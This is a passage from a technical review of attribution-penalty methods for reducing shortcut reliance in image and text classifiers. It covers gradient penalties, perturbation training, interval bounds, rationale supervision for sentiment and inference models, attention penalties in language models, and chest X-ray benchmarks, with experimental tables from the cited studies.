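The theorem is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof that a gradient penalty must fail without smoothing. Its hidden constants depend on the data and can be negative, in which case the inequality can hold even if there is no change. The proof also treats the fitted coefficients as fixed when it averages over length scales, although they depend on those scales. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Heo and colleagues also derive a change that scales with the sum of the squared weights, which is consistent with the effect of the weight penalty on the curved boundary.

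The second theorem concerns training on examples whose shortcut has been altered:

$$|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,r\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest shift in the shortcut, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. If the loss is low everywhere, $C$ and the bound are both zero, however wiggly the function is along the other feature. The theorem doesn't show that training will make $C$ small.

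### Training on perturbed irrelevant features

Heo and colleagues therefore proposed to change the masked features during training and require the same label. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on irrelevant features, the loss for one example is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

where $\alpha$ weights the second term, and $\kappa$ limits how far each masked feature can move. The loss contains no attribution, and its second term measures the network's behaviour directly.

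For the flat-ended shortcut, a limit of $\kappa = 1$ lets the training code switch the shortcut on or off, which moves the output by 1. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the output moves by at most 0.032, so the loss would barely discourage the shortcut.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random noise. Adversarial perturbation searches for a harmful change in seven gradient steps, but it can miss the worst one. Interval bounds pass the whole range of each masked feature through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Training then uses the lowest score in that range for the correct class and the highest for each of the others.

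Interval bounds can be far too wide. Suppose two units both compute $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks.

### Why the two methods work better together

Ordinary Decoy MNIST was too easy to reveal differences between the methods, so Heo and colleagues used their half-image decoy, which also swaps places with the digit at random. In the test images, the decoy always indicates a wrong digit. The validation images were built the same way, so they could choose settings on data where the shortcut failed.

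The experiments also used photographs of plant leaves and skin lesions. A constant average value replaced the backgrounds in the leaf test images. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any group in a dataset, where the groups are individual digits, healthy or infected leaves, or combinations of diagnosis and patch for the skin lesions. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

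| Training | Decoy, accuracy | Decoy, worst group | Plants, worst group | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
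| Interval and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On the decoy images, the gradient penalty and the two stronger perturbation methods perform too similarly to rank. In a separate test of settings in the same paper, the gradient penalty reaches 64.1 per cent at best, and adversarial perturbation reaches 74.6 per cent with a slightly smaller limit. Combining the methods raises the result to 96.9 per cent, a gain much larger than these discrepancies.

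Random noise did poorly because a network can average it away. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has $D$ irrelevant features, each an exact copy of the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. If training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the best weights are

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{each}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

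With $K = 10$, a single irrelevant feature gets 9 per cent of the total weight, but 1,000 of them together get 99 per cent. Averaging them removes almost all the noise that makes each one unreliable. Half an image contains hundreds of such copies.

This argument doesn't apply to adversarial perturbation, which can push every copy in the same direction so that the changes add up. Heo and colleagues attribute the weakness of adversarial perturbation to its search for the worst change, which is harder to find when there are many features to alter. Interval bounds don't need this search, but models trained with them also relied somewhat on the decoy.

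A gradient penalty covers every masked pixel at once, without a search, but only at the training images. Heo and colleagues measured the size of the gradient on the decoy and its ratio to the gradient on the digit. The median size was 0.0023 and the median ratio 0.26 with the gradient penalty, compared with 6.7 and 0.05 with interval bounds. The penalty had weakened the network's response to both the digit and the decoy, whereas interval training had kept a strong response to the digit without fully suppressing the response to the decoy. When the two methods were used together, both the size and the ratio were low.

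These scores are input gradients, which the penalty directly targets, and their size also depends on the scale of the network's output. So the combined method's accuracy on images where the decoy is wrong is stronger evidence for the explanation.

Penalizing a different attribution did not remove the need for perturbation. On the decoy images, accuracy was 26.7 per cent with a penalty on integrated gradients and 14.5 per cent with a penalty on contextual decomposition. Adding adversarial perturbation raised accuracy to 80.5 and 84.8 per cent, respectively.

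On the skin photographs, the gradient penalty multiplied training time by 2.3 compared with ordinary training. Interval bounds multiplied it by 2.2 and adversarial perturbation by 4.9. Adding the gradient penalty to these methods raised the factors to 3.5 and 7.0, respectively.

### Small and large changes to real photographs

Heo and colleagues also added increasingly strong noise to the backgrounds of the leaf photographs. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

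| Training | Noise level 1 | Noise level 10 | Noise level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 59.8 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.6 | 68.7 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 69.8 | 69.5 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty was enough for weak noise, but under strong noise the penalized network did no better than an ordinary one. We would expect this if the penalty made the network insensitive to small changes in the input but not to large ones. The test somewhat favours the combined method, because its training included altered backgrounds.

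The results are similar on a subset of ImageNet with masks for irrelevant regions. Noise in those regions lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.4 to 87.5 per cent. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell less, from 88.3 to 82.2 per cent, but was lower than the ordinary network's on both clean and noisy images. With both methods, accuracy fell only from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent.

The gains on skin lesions are less convincing. The worst-group figures depend on the balance between two kinds of error, because only benign lesions have coloured patches. The accuracy for each group, in per cent, makes this clearer.

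| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

The penalized networks recognized more of the unpatched benign lesions but missed more cancers. The average of the first and last columns measures how well a network tells lesions apart when no patch is present. It is 67.8 per cent for ordinary training, 65.2 for the gradient penalty and 70.0 for the combination. The shift towards "benign" predictions could occur because the networks no longer treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, but a different decision threshold could also produce it.

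A more direct test replaced each patch with its average colour, so that it looked roughly like skin. Accuracy on these benign lesions fell from 99.0 to 62.2 per cent after adversarial training and from 98.5 to 81.6 per cent after interval training. Adding the gradient penalty to interval training gave 82.5 per cent. The results varied widely between runs, and Heo and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary network. Still, drops this large suggest that the networks continued to rely on the patches after training meant to reduce that reliance.

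### Penalizing the gradient over a neighbourhood

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to gradient penalties but removed the restriction to training points. They penalize the largest gradient that occurs anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of the example, when only the masked features move:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\big\rVert$$

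For the flat-ended shortcut with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the largest slope is 0.66, but the output changes by at most 0.032. This penalty can therefore discourage the function even when the neighbourhood is too small to include the switch from 0 to 1.

If the gradient on the masked features stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, the output cannot change by more than $\delta\epsilon$ within it. This follows from the mean value theorem and requires no assumption about curvature. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $\delta\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$, and their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature, which is not true in general.

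They approximated the maximum with random samples, an adversarial search or interval bounds. They tested the penalty on the original Decoy MNIST, which has a small square in the corner of each image, and on the leaf and lesion images. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 22.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Gradient penalty at the training points | 85.4 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
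| Interval perturbation and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, interval bounds | 94.7 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

Adding interval perturbation to the gradient penalty gained less than 3 points on Decoy MNIST, compared with almost 49 on the half-image decoys. This fits the explanation that the two methods need to be combined mainly when there are many irrelevant features. The neighbourhood penalty did better than the combination on Decoy MNIST and the leaves, but the difference on the lesions is well within the variation between runs.

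In the same experiments, Ghitu and colleagues held the penalty on the weights fixed and supplied masks for fewer and fewer Decoy MNIST images. The accuracy of the older methods, the gradient penalty and those of Heo and colleagues, hardly changed, but it fell quickly when the weight penalty was changed. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that general smoothing may have done more than the masks to reduce reliance on the shortcut. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison on Decoy MNIST, in which arbitrary masks gave only a small part of the benefit of correct ones. The two studies used different networks and settings, which may affect the balance between masks and smoothing.

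The interval version of the neighbourhood penalty needed no weight penalty on Decoy MNIST, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks. But accuracy fell rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and interval bounds become uninformative in large networks. A neighbourhood penalty also does not prevent substitution. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can rely more on some shortcuts when others are penalised, and they leave it to whoever draws the masks to find every shortcut.

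## Sentiment classifiers trained on human rationales: which attributions change

In text, annotators more often mark what a classifier should use, whereas the masks on leaf and skin photographs marked what a network should ignore. Someone who labels the review "A superb new film from a famous director" as positive would mark "superb" as the reason. A classifier might instead learn that famous directors get good reviews, which wouldn't help it with reviews of restaurants.

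An attribution penalty can train the classifier to give "superb" the highest attribution score. Matching the attributions to the words annotators marked is meant to make the classifier rely on those words, which should in turn make it more accurate on other kinds of text. Early studies measured that accuracy, but their evidence of reliance came mostly from the same attributions the penalty had trained.

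### Early evidence from new datasets

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, trained a pretrained transformer called BigBird on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection of sentences from film reviews. The version of their loss that worked best for sentiment was

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\phi_t - r_t\right|$$

where $\phi_t$ is the attribution of word $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r_t$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. They then tested the classifier on three kinds of review it had not seen in training. The figures are percentage accuracies.

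| Attribution in the penalty | Film sentences | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Attention in the top layer | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Neither penalty helped on the film sentences, but both raised accuracy on all the new datasets. The largest gain, 6.3 points on long film reviews, is also the least certain. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the unpenalized runs on those reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the gain has a standard error of about 4 points.

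Joshi and colleagues also used film reviews that people had edited to change their meaning. With the attention penalty, the classifier got the original and every edited version right for 81.3 per cent of reviews, up from 73.9 per cent. On the new datasets, marking every word from a general list of sentiment words worked about as well as marking each sentence individually, so simple vocabulary may provide much of the useful information.

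Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) ran each method 25 times in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, which gave them stronger statistics. In their task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They fine-tuned BERT on about 550,000 pairs from the SNLI dataset. The penalty applied to the top layer's attention from the summary token, whose final vector the classifier uses for its prediction. If people had marked four words, the target was a quarter of the attention on each.

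As a control, they shuffled the targets within each sentence, so that the penalty favoured arbitrary words. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The hard pairs are test pairs that a model misclassifies when it reads only the second sentence. MNLI is a dataset with other kinds of text.

| Test pairs | No penalty | Marked words | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI, hard pairs | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
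| MNLI | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

The gains are small, but the control suggests they depend on which words people marked. There was no gain on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult pairs.

It is less clear why the marks helped. Stacey and colleagues found that attention moved from full stops and words such as "a" and "is" to nouns and verbs, and from the second sentence to the first. The first sentence's share of attention also rose from 31 to 54 per cent in the layer below, which the penalty did not target. This suggests a change beyond the top layer, but the evidence is still attention, which can change without affecting the predictions.

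### Attributions for one layer and for the whole network

Every layer of a transformer mixes the vectors of different words, so by the top layer, the vector at the position of "superb" also contains information from the rest of the sentence. High attention to that position therefore doesn't mean the prediction depends mainly on the word "superb".

Attention rollout is a method that follows this mixing through all the layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix, because each position also keeps part of its old vector, then multiplies the results:

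$$R = \tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I$$

Suppose a network has two layers and three positions: the summary token, "superb" and "director". In the first layer, "superb" attends only to "director", and the summary token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the summary token attends only to "superb".

| Attribution for the summary token | Summary token | "superb" | "director" |
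|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Top-layer attention matches the human rationale perfectly, while rollout gives the two words equal scores. A penalty on top-layer attention would therefore be zero and would not reduce the network's use of "director". A penalty on rollout would be positive, and its gradient would act directly on the attention weights in both layers.

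### Three guided methods, three checks

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, used this difference to test the first step of the argument. They trained BigBird on 6,920 film-review sentences from the same treebank and repeated each kind of training with 15 random seeds. The training guided attributions from top-layer attention, attention rollout and input times gradient, the last two of which cover the whole network.

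Three other whole-network methods were used only to check the trained classifiers. ALTI resembles rollout but also takes into account the vectors that attention combines. DecompX splits each vector into contributions from the input words and carries them through every component of the transformer's layers, including those that rollout and ALTI leave out. A second version of DecompX continues through the final classification layer. On the unpenalized classifier, removing or keeping the top-scoring words showed that these three were the most faithful of the six methods.

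Plausibility was measured by the AUC for telling marked words from unmarked ones, where random scores would give 50 per cent. The rows show what the penalty targeted, and the columns show which attribution method was applied to the finished classifier.

| Penalty | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
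| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding top-layer attention raised its agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, but both versions of DecompX stayed within 0.3 points of their original scores. ALTI rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because its calculation includes the top layer's attention weights. The contrast arose because the classifier could still combine marked and unmarked words in the lower layers, where attention changed much less. Its agreement with the rationales rose from 37 to 45 in the layer just below the top and hardly changed further down.

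Penalizing the two whole-network methods barely changed even their own scores. One reason is that Ferreira and colleagues chose the penalty weight, from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, that gave the lowest prediction loss on held-out film sentences, which favours a penalty that interferes little with training. Training a classifier on the rollout penalty alone reduced that penalty to 0.032, but ordinary joint training left it at 0.064.

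### Forcing the penalty down

To find out what happens when the attributions really do match, they turned the penalty into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega(\theta) \le b$$

Here $\Omega$ is the attribution penalty, and the bound $b$ is close to the lowest value that training on the penalty alone can reach. A standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the fixed penalty weight with a multiplier $\mu$ that changes during training:

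$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\mu \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mu\big(\Omega(\theta) - b\big)$$

$\mu$ grows while the penalty is above the bound, giving the penalty more weight, and shrinks once the penalty falls below it, so that the prediction loss counts for more. With rollout, this brought the penalty down to 0.033.

| Constrained attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
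|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Constraining top-layer attention raised its own score further but still left the DecompX score unchanged. Constraining rollout raised the scores from every method, including DecompX, whose score rose from 57.5 to 81.3. The DecompX increase is good evidence that the marked words had gained influence throughout the network, because DecompX analyses more of the computation than rollout does and the training did not use it.

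This is still indirect evidence about reliance. The removal tests that supported DecompX used the unpenalized classifier, and a method can become less faithful after training changes the network. One could measure reliance directly by deleting the marked words from reviews and comparing how much each classifier's output changes.

Predictions were worse when the marked words had a stronger influence. The table gives macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative reviews) in per cent. IMDB is another collection of film reviews.

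| Training | Film sentences | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention penalty | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout penalty | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Attention constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input × gradient constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

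### Why accuracy on new reviews improved

The ordinary penalties improved predictions on new reviews, as Joshi and colleagues had found, but greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The rollout penalty raised F1 on long film reviews from 91.0 to 92.7 while barely changing any attribution. Constraining attention made its maps more plausible than the ordinary attention penalty did, but the improvement in predictions disappeared. The only two kinds of training that clearly raised the DecompX scores also lowered F1 on every dataset.

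Across individual runs, the plausibility of a classifier's attributions did not predict its F1 on new reviews either, even when Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility on those same reviews. A designer therefore couldn't pick the run that generalizes best by choosing the one with the most human-like attributions.

Their results suggest that the penalty mainly prevents bad runs. Some unpenalized classifiers did very poorly on long film reviews, and the attention penalty reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Bad runs can greatly affect an average of three, so avoiding them may also explain part of the 6.3-point gain in *ER-Test*. With 15 runs, the gain on these reviews was 2.1 points with a standard error of about 1.3. The gain on Yelp was smaller, at 0.7 points, but clearer.

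Training settings may also have contributed. Tuning for the lowest prediction loss led to a lower learning rate for the attention penalty than for the unpenalized classifier, and to a shorter maximum training time for the rollout penalty (15 passes over the data instead of 25). Either change could affect accuracy on new text even if the rationales had no effect.

A general smoothing effect is another possibility. For sentence pairs, the control with shuffled words counts against it, because arbitrary targets did worse than no targets. Running the same control for sentiment would show whether the content of the rationales matters there too.

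The constrained results don't rule out that a classifier might generalize better if it relied somewhat more on the marked words without losing so much overall accuracy. Constraining rollout lowered performance by 3.3 points on the film sentences but only 1.5 to 2.5 points on the new datasets, which narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. Constraining the input times the gradient widened the gap, lowering performance by 2.8 points on the film sentences and 15.2 on long film reviews.

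The study covers one task and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think results on other tasks are unlikely to differ, but in sentence-pair tasks a classifier can ignore half of its input, and a penalty that draws attention to the first sentence could correct that. ALTI and DecompX needed too much time or memory for the long film reviews. For unfamiliar text, these methods were tested on 50 short Yelp reviews, which a language model marked before the researchers corrected its markings.

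### Whether the marked words are the right target

These results may reflect flaws in the rationales rather than in the method. In "not worth the price", an annotator might mark "worth" and leave out "not", and a classifier that matched those marks too closely would misclassify the review. For the film sentences, people rated the sentiment of individual phrases and a program converted the ratings into marked words, so the marks are less direct than the term "human rationale" suggests.

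The penalties also set strict targets for how much each word should count. A target of 1 for every marked word treats "superb" and "nice" as equally important. Joshi and colleagues doubt that marked words usually matter equally, and they tested a looser penalty that requires only that each marked word score higher than every unmarked one. This penalty gave some of the best results on sentence pairs, but when word scores were computed as the input times the gradient, it lowered average accuracy on long film reviews to 84.5 per cent.

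In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) examined how much the unmarked words contribute. They fine-tuned four small transformers on 14 versions of several language tasks and compared each model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the marked words alone. BERT and GPT-Neo made far more correct predictions on the texts where removing the unmarked words lowered confidence most than on those where it lowered confidence least or raised it. Their correct predictions therefore often depended on words that a strict penalty would train them to ignore. For the other two models, Pythia and ModernBERT, the difference was small or reversed.

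They also trained each model with a penalty on top-layer attention. The penalty raised average F1 in 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model, so it was about as likely to hurt as to help. The largest gain was in BERT's recognition of arguments on topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14 per cent. Two models that read only from left to right did not improve on that task.

In one dataset of hateful posts, several annotators had marked words as rationales. Rationales that included every word anyone had marked mostly worked better than those that included only the words all of them had marked. This supports the idea that narrow rationales leave out useful evidence, although Kamp and colleagues trained each model only three times per task.

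A word can also be strong evidence for a label without distinguishing it from similar labels. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* gives the example of requests to a voice assistant, where "alarm" suggests both setting an alarm and checking one. "Check" separates the two labels, so it should get a high score under the paper's method. The method gives a large language model the text and the full list of labels, hides random sets of words, and records the probability of the correct label each time. A linear fit to these results gives each word a score, and the scores become targets for the integrated gradients of a much smaller classifier. These classifiers were more accurate in tests with full training data, with few examples, and with adversarial changes to the text.

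Another option is to train the network to predict the marked words with a separate output layer, without penalizing any attribution. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert did this for hate speech in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), and also trained the network to remove information about which group a post targets. The training used neither integrated gradients nor SHAP, but agreement with the rationales improved under both. This agreement measures only plausibility.

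### Penalties in larger language models

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, applied an attention penalty to language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. People wrote a few examples of which words in a problem determine which words in its answer, and another language model used these to mark the rest of the training data. The penalty is

$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\; \alpha - \frac{C_i}{N_i}\right)$$

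where $C_i$ is the average attention that the model gives to the marked words when it generates word $i$ of the answer, and $N_i$ is the average for the other words. The penalty is zero once the ratio reaches $\alpha$. In one set of experiments on reasoning problems, $\alpha$ was at most 0.3, so the marked words needed only 30 per cent as much attention as the others. Even this can require a change, because language models often give much of their attention to tokens that carry no meaning.

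The attention is an average over all layers and heads, but unlike rollout, averaging doesn't track how information passes from layer to layer. In the two-layer example, the average attention from the summary token would be 0.5 on itself, 0.5 on "superb" and 0 on "director", so it would still miss the indirect influence of "director".

Han and colleagues tested behaviour by having a model predict lung cancer risk from a list of attributes. In training, irrelevant attributes such as clothing size varied in proportion to real causes in the task, such as weight. The test below removed that link, so a model that relied on clothing size would make mistakes. The figures are percentage accuracies.

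| Model and task | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, small training set | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium training set | 64.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large training set | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder task | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder task, all weights trained | 25.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder task, few weights trained | 38.7 | 46.1 |

The penalty reduced the models' reliance on the misleading attributes, since these no longer helped predict the answer. The 26-point gain on the medium training set is probably not typical. Without the penalty, accuracy fell sharply between the small and medium sets and recovered on the large one, which could reflect an unlucky training run. The average gain on this kind of test was 7.6 points across all models and settings.

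On ordinary mathematics and reasoning problems, the average gain was only 1.6 points. Setting $\alpha$ too high lowered accuracy on the cancer task, which fits the finding that strong constraints on sentiment classifiers interfere with prediction. Fel and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but they penalized attributions to an internal concept, not to words in the input.

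*Learning to Focus* (2025) uses attributions to edit the training text instead of penalizing the attributions themselves. It uses gradients to find words that mislead a language model's reasoning, then masks those words before a student model learns from a teacher. The student never receives the masked words during that training, so it can't learn to combine them with the others in its lower layers. But if the method masks a word that the answer depends on, the student loses that evidence completely, whereas a penalized model could still use it.

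## Image benchmarks with known shortcuts: attributions and behaviour measured separately

Researchers can measure a network's behaviour without using attributions by reversing a planted shortcut in the test images, then check whether behaviour and attributions improve together. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected that they would in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They started from the assumption, made in earlier work on medical images, that attributions in the wrong place are a sign of poor generalization.

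### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In the simplest dataset, a network has to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box sits in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right if there are two. The test images reverse this, so a network that used only the box would have an AUC of 0.

The other two datasets contain real chest X-rays. In one, the task is to detect an enlarged heart in images from two medical centres. In training, 90 per cent of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one centre, and in testing 90 per cent came from the other. The mask covered the edges of the image because earlier networks trained on these collections often gave high scores to the patient's shoulder. In the other dataset, the task is to detect pneumonia. The shortcut is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back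 to front, and boxes mark the regions that show the disease.

Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using the masks. One was Ross and colleagues' penalty, and another, GradMask, penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits. This removes the factor $(1-2p)$ from Ross and colleagues' penalty, so GradMask still has an effect when the network is undecided. A third, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region and penalizes the distance between the network's internal representations of the original and shuffled images. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and trains the first to make them indistinguishable. The simplest method is to train on the shuffled images alone.

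The table shows the results on test images with the shortcut reversed. Overlap is the area shared by the relevant region and the highest-scoring pixels, divided by the total area they cover. The pixel scores come from occlusion, which none of the methods used in training.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
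| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

For enlarged hearts, training on shuffled images gave the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the largest gain in AUC while overlap halved. GradMask raised the overlap of input gradients on the pneumonia images from 0.10 to 0.17, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Across individual training runs, AUC and overlap rose together on the images of crosses but not on the X-rays.

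One explanation is that the box occupies one part of the image, while the direction of the beam changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso. A mask can't cover a difference that also appears inside the relevant region. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned from the lungs can respond to similar shapes in the shoulder. High attribution scores outside the region therefore don't prove that the network learned a shortcut there.

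The table is less reliable as a ranking of the methods. For Ross and colleagues' penalty, the selected weight on both X-ray tasks was 0.0001, the lowest value available in the search, so the penalty was barely active. When Viviano and colleagues widened the search for ActDiff, the selected weight for pneumonia was about $10^{-12}$, which should have almost no effect, and the AUC was 0.71. The learning rate was nearly 600 times lower than in ordinary training, which may explain much of the gain.

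These searches used validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed. When the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images, Viviano and colleagues couldn't use them to choose the weights, so they set every weight to 1. With that setting, GradMask still raised the test AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.64 to 0.74, but every method stayed below 0.5 on pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation images from a different environment, such as another hospital, so that the designer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is.

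### When plausible attributions predict correct answers

Attribution penalties can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the annotations. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) shows this for visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about pictures. Two methods that align attributions with the regions people consider relevant raised accuracy from 40.1 per cent to 48.2 and 49.1 per cent on a test set with a different mix of answers from the training set. Using irrelevant regions instead raised it to 48.0 and 49.2 per cent. In all four cases, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84 per cent to between 71 and 76 per cent, which suggests that the penalties helped by keeping the network from fitting the training answers too closely.

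*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tries to make better use of the annotations by training the network to answer correctly from the important objects alone, be uncertain without them, give no attribution to unimportant objects, and match its attributions to the human annotations. On computer-generated scenes with an altered mix of questions, accuracy rose from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent. With random annotations it fell to 33.3 per cent, so the content of the annotations mattered here.

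The most accurate network had less plausible attributions than the ordinary network, with a rank correlation with the human annotations of 0.23 compared with 0.29. The alignment objective alone raised the correlation to 0.37, but accuracy only to 41.6 per cent.

To explain this, Ying and colleagues grouped 4 million individual predictions by how faithful their attributions were. When the attributions were faithful, predictions with the most plausible ones were correct about 90 per cent of the time, and those with the least plausible ones about 12.5 per cent. When the attributions were unfaithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. This makes sense if a plausible attribution is evidence of good reasoning only when it describes what the network did. But this is a correlation, and easy questions might produce both faithful attributions and correct answers.

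Ying and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which networks would do well on the altered questions. Accuracy on familiar questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on altered ones. Adding measures of how the networks responded when important or unimportant objects were removed did not improve the prediction. Such tests can show how a network treats particular objects in familiar data and still be a poor guide to its accuracy on other data.

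Faulty annotations may have hidden some of the benefit of these methods in visual question answering. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30 per cent of the training questions in a large dataset came with all the visual information needed to answer them. The networks receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the detector often misses or mislabels the relevant ones. The usual annotations also mark any object in roughly the right place as relevant, and more than half of the marked objects were not. With the ordinary data, the VisFIS objectives raised accuracy on the altered questions by 0.9 points. After Reich and Schultz corrected the objects and annotations used in training, the gain was 3.3 points, or 6.3 points on test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

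### Three shortcuts and four objectives

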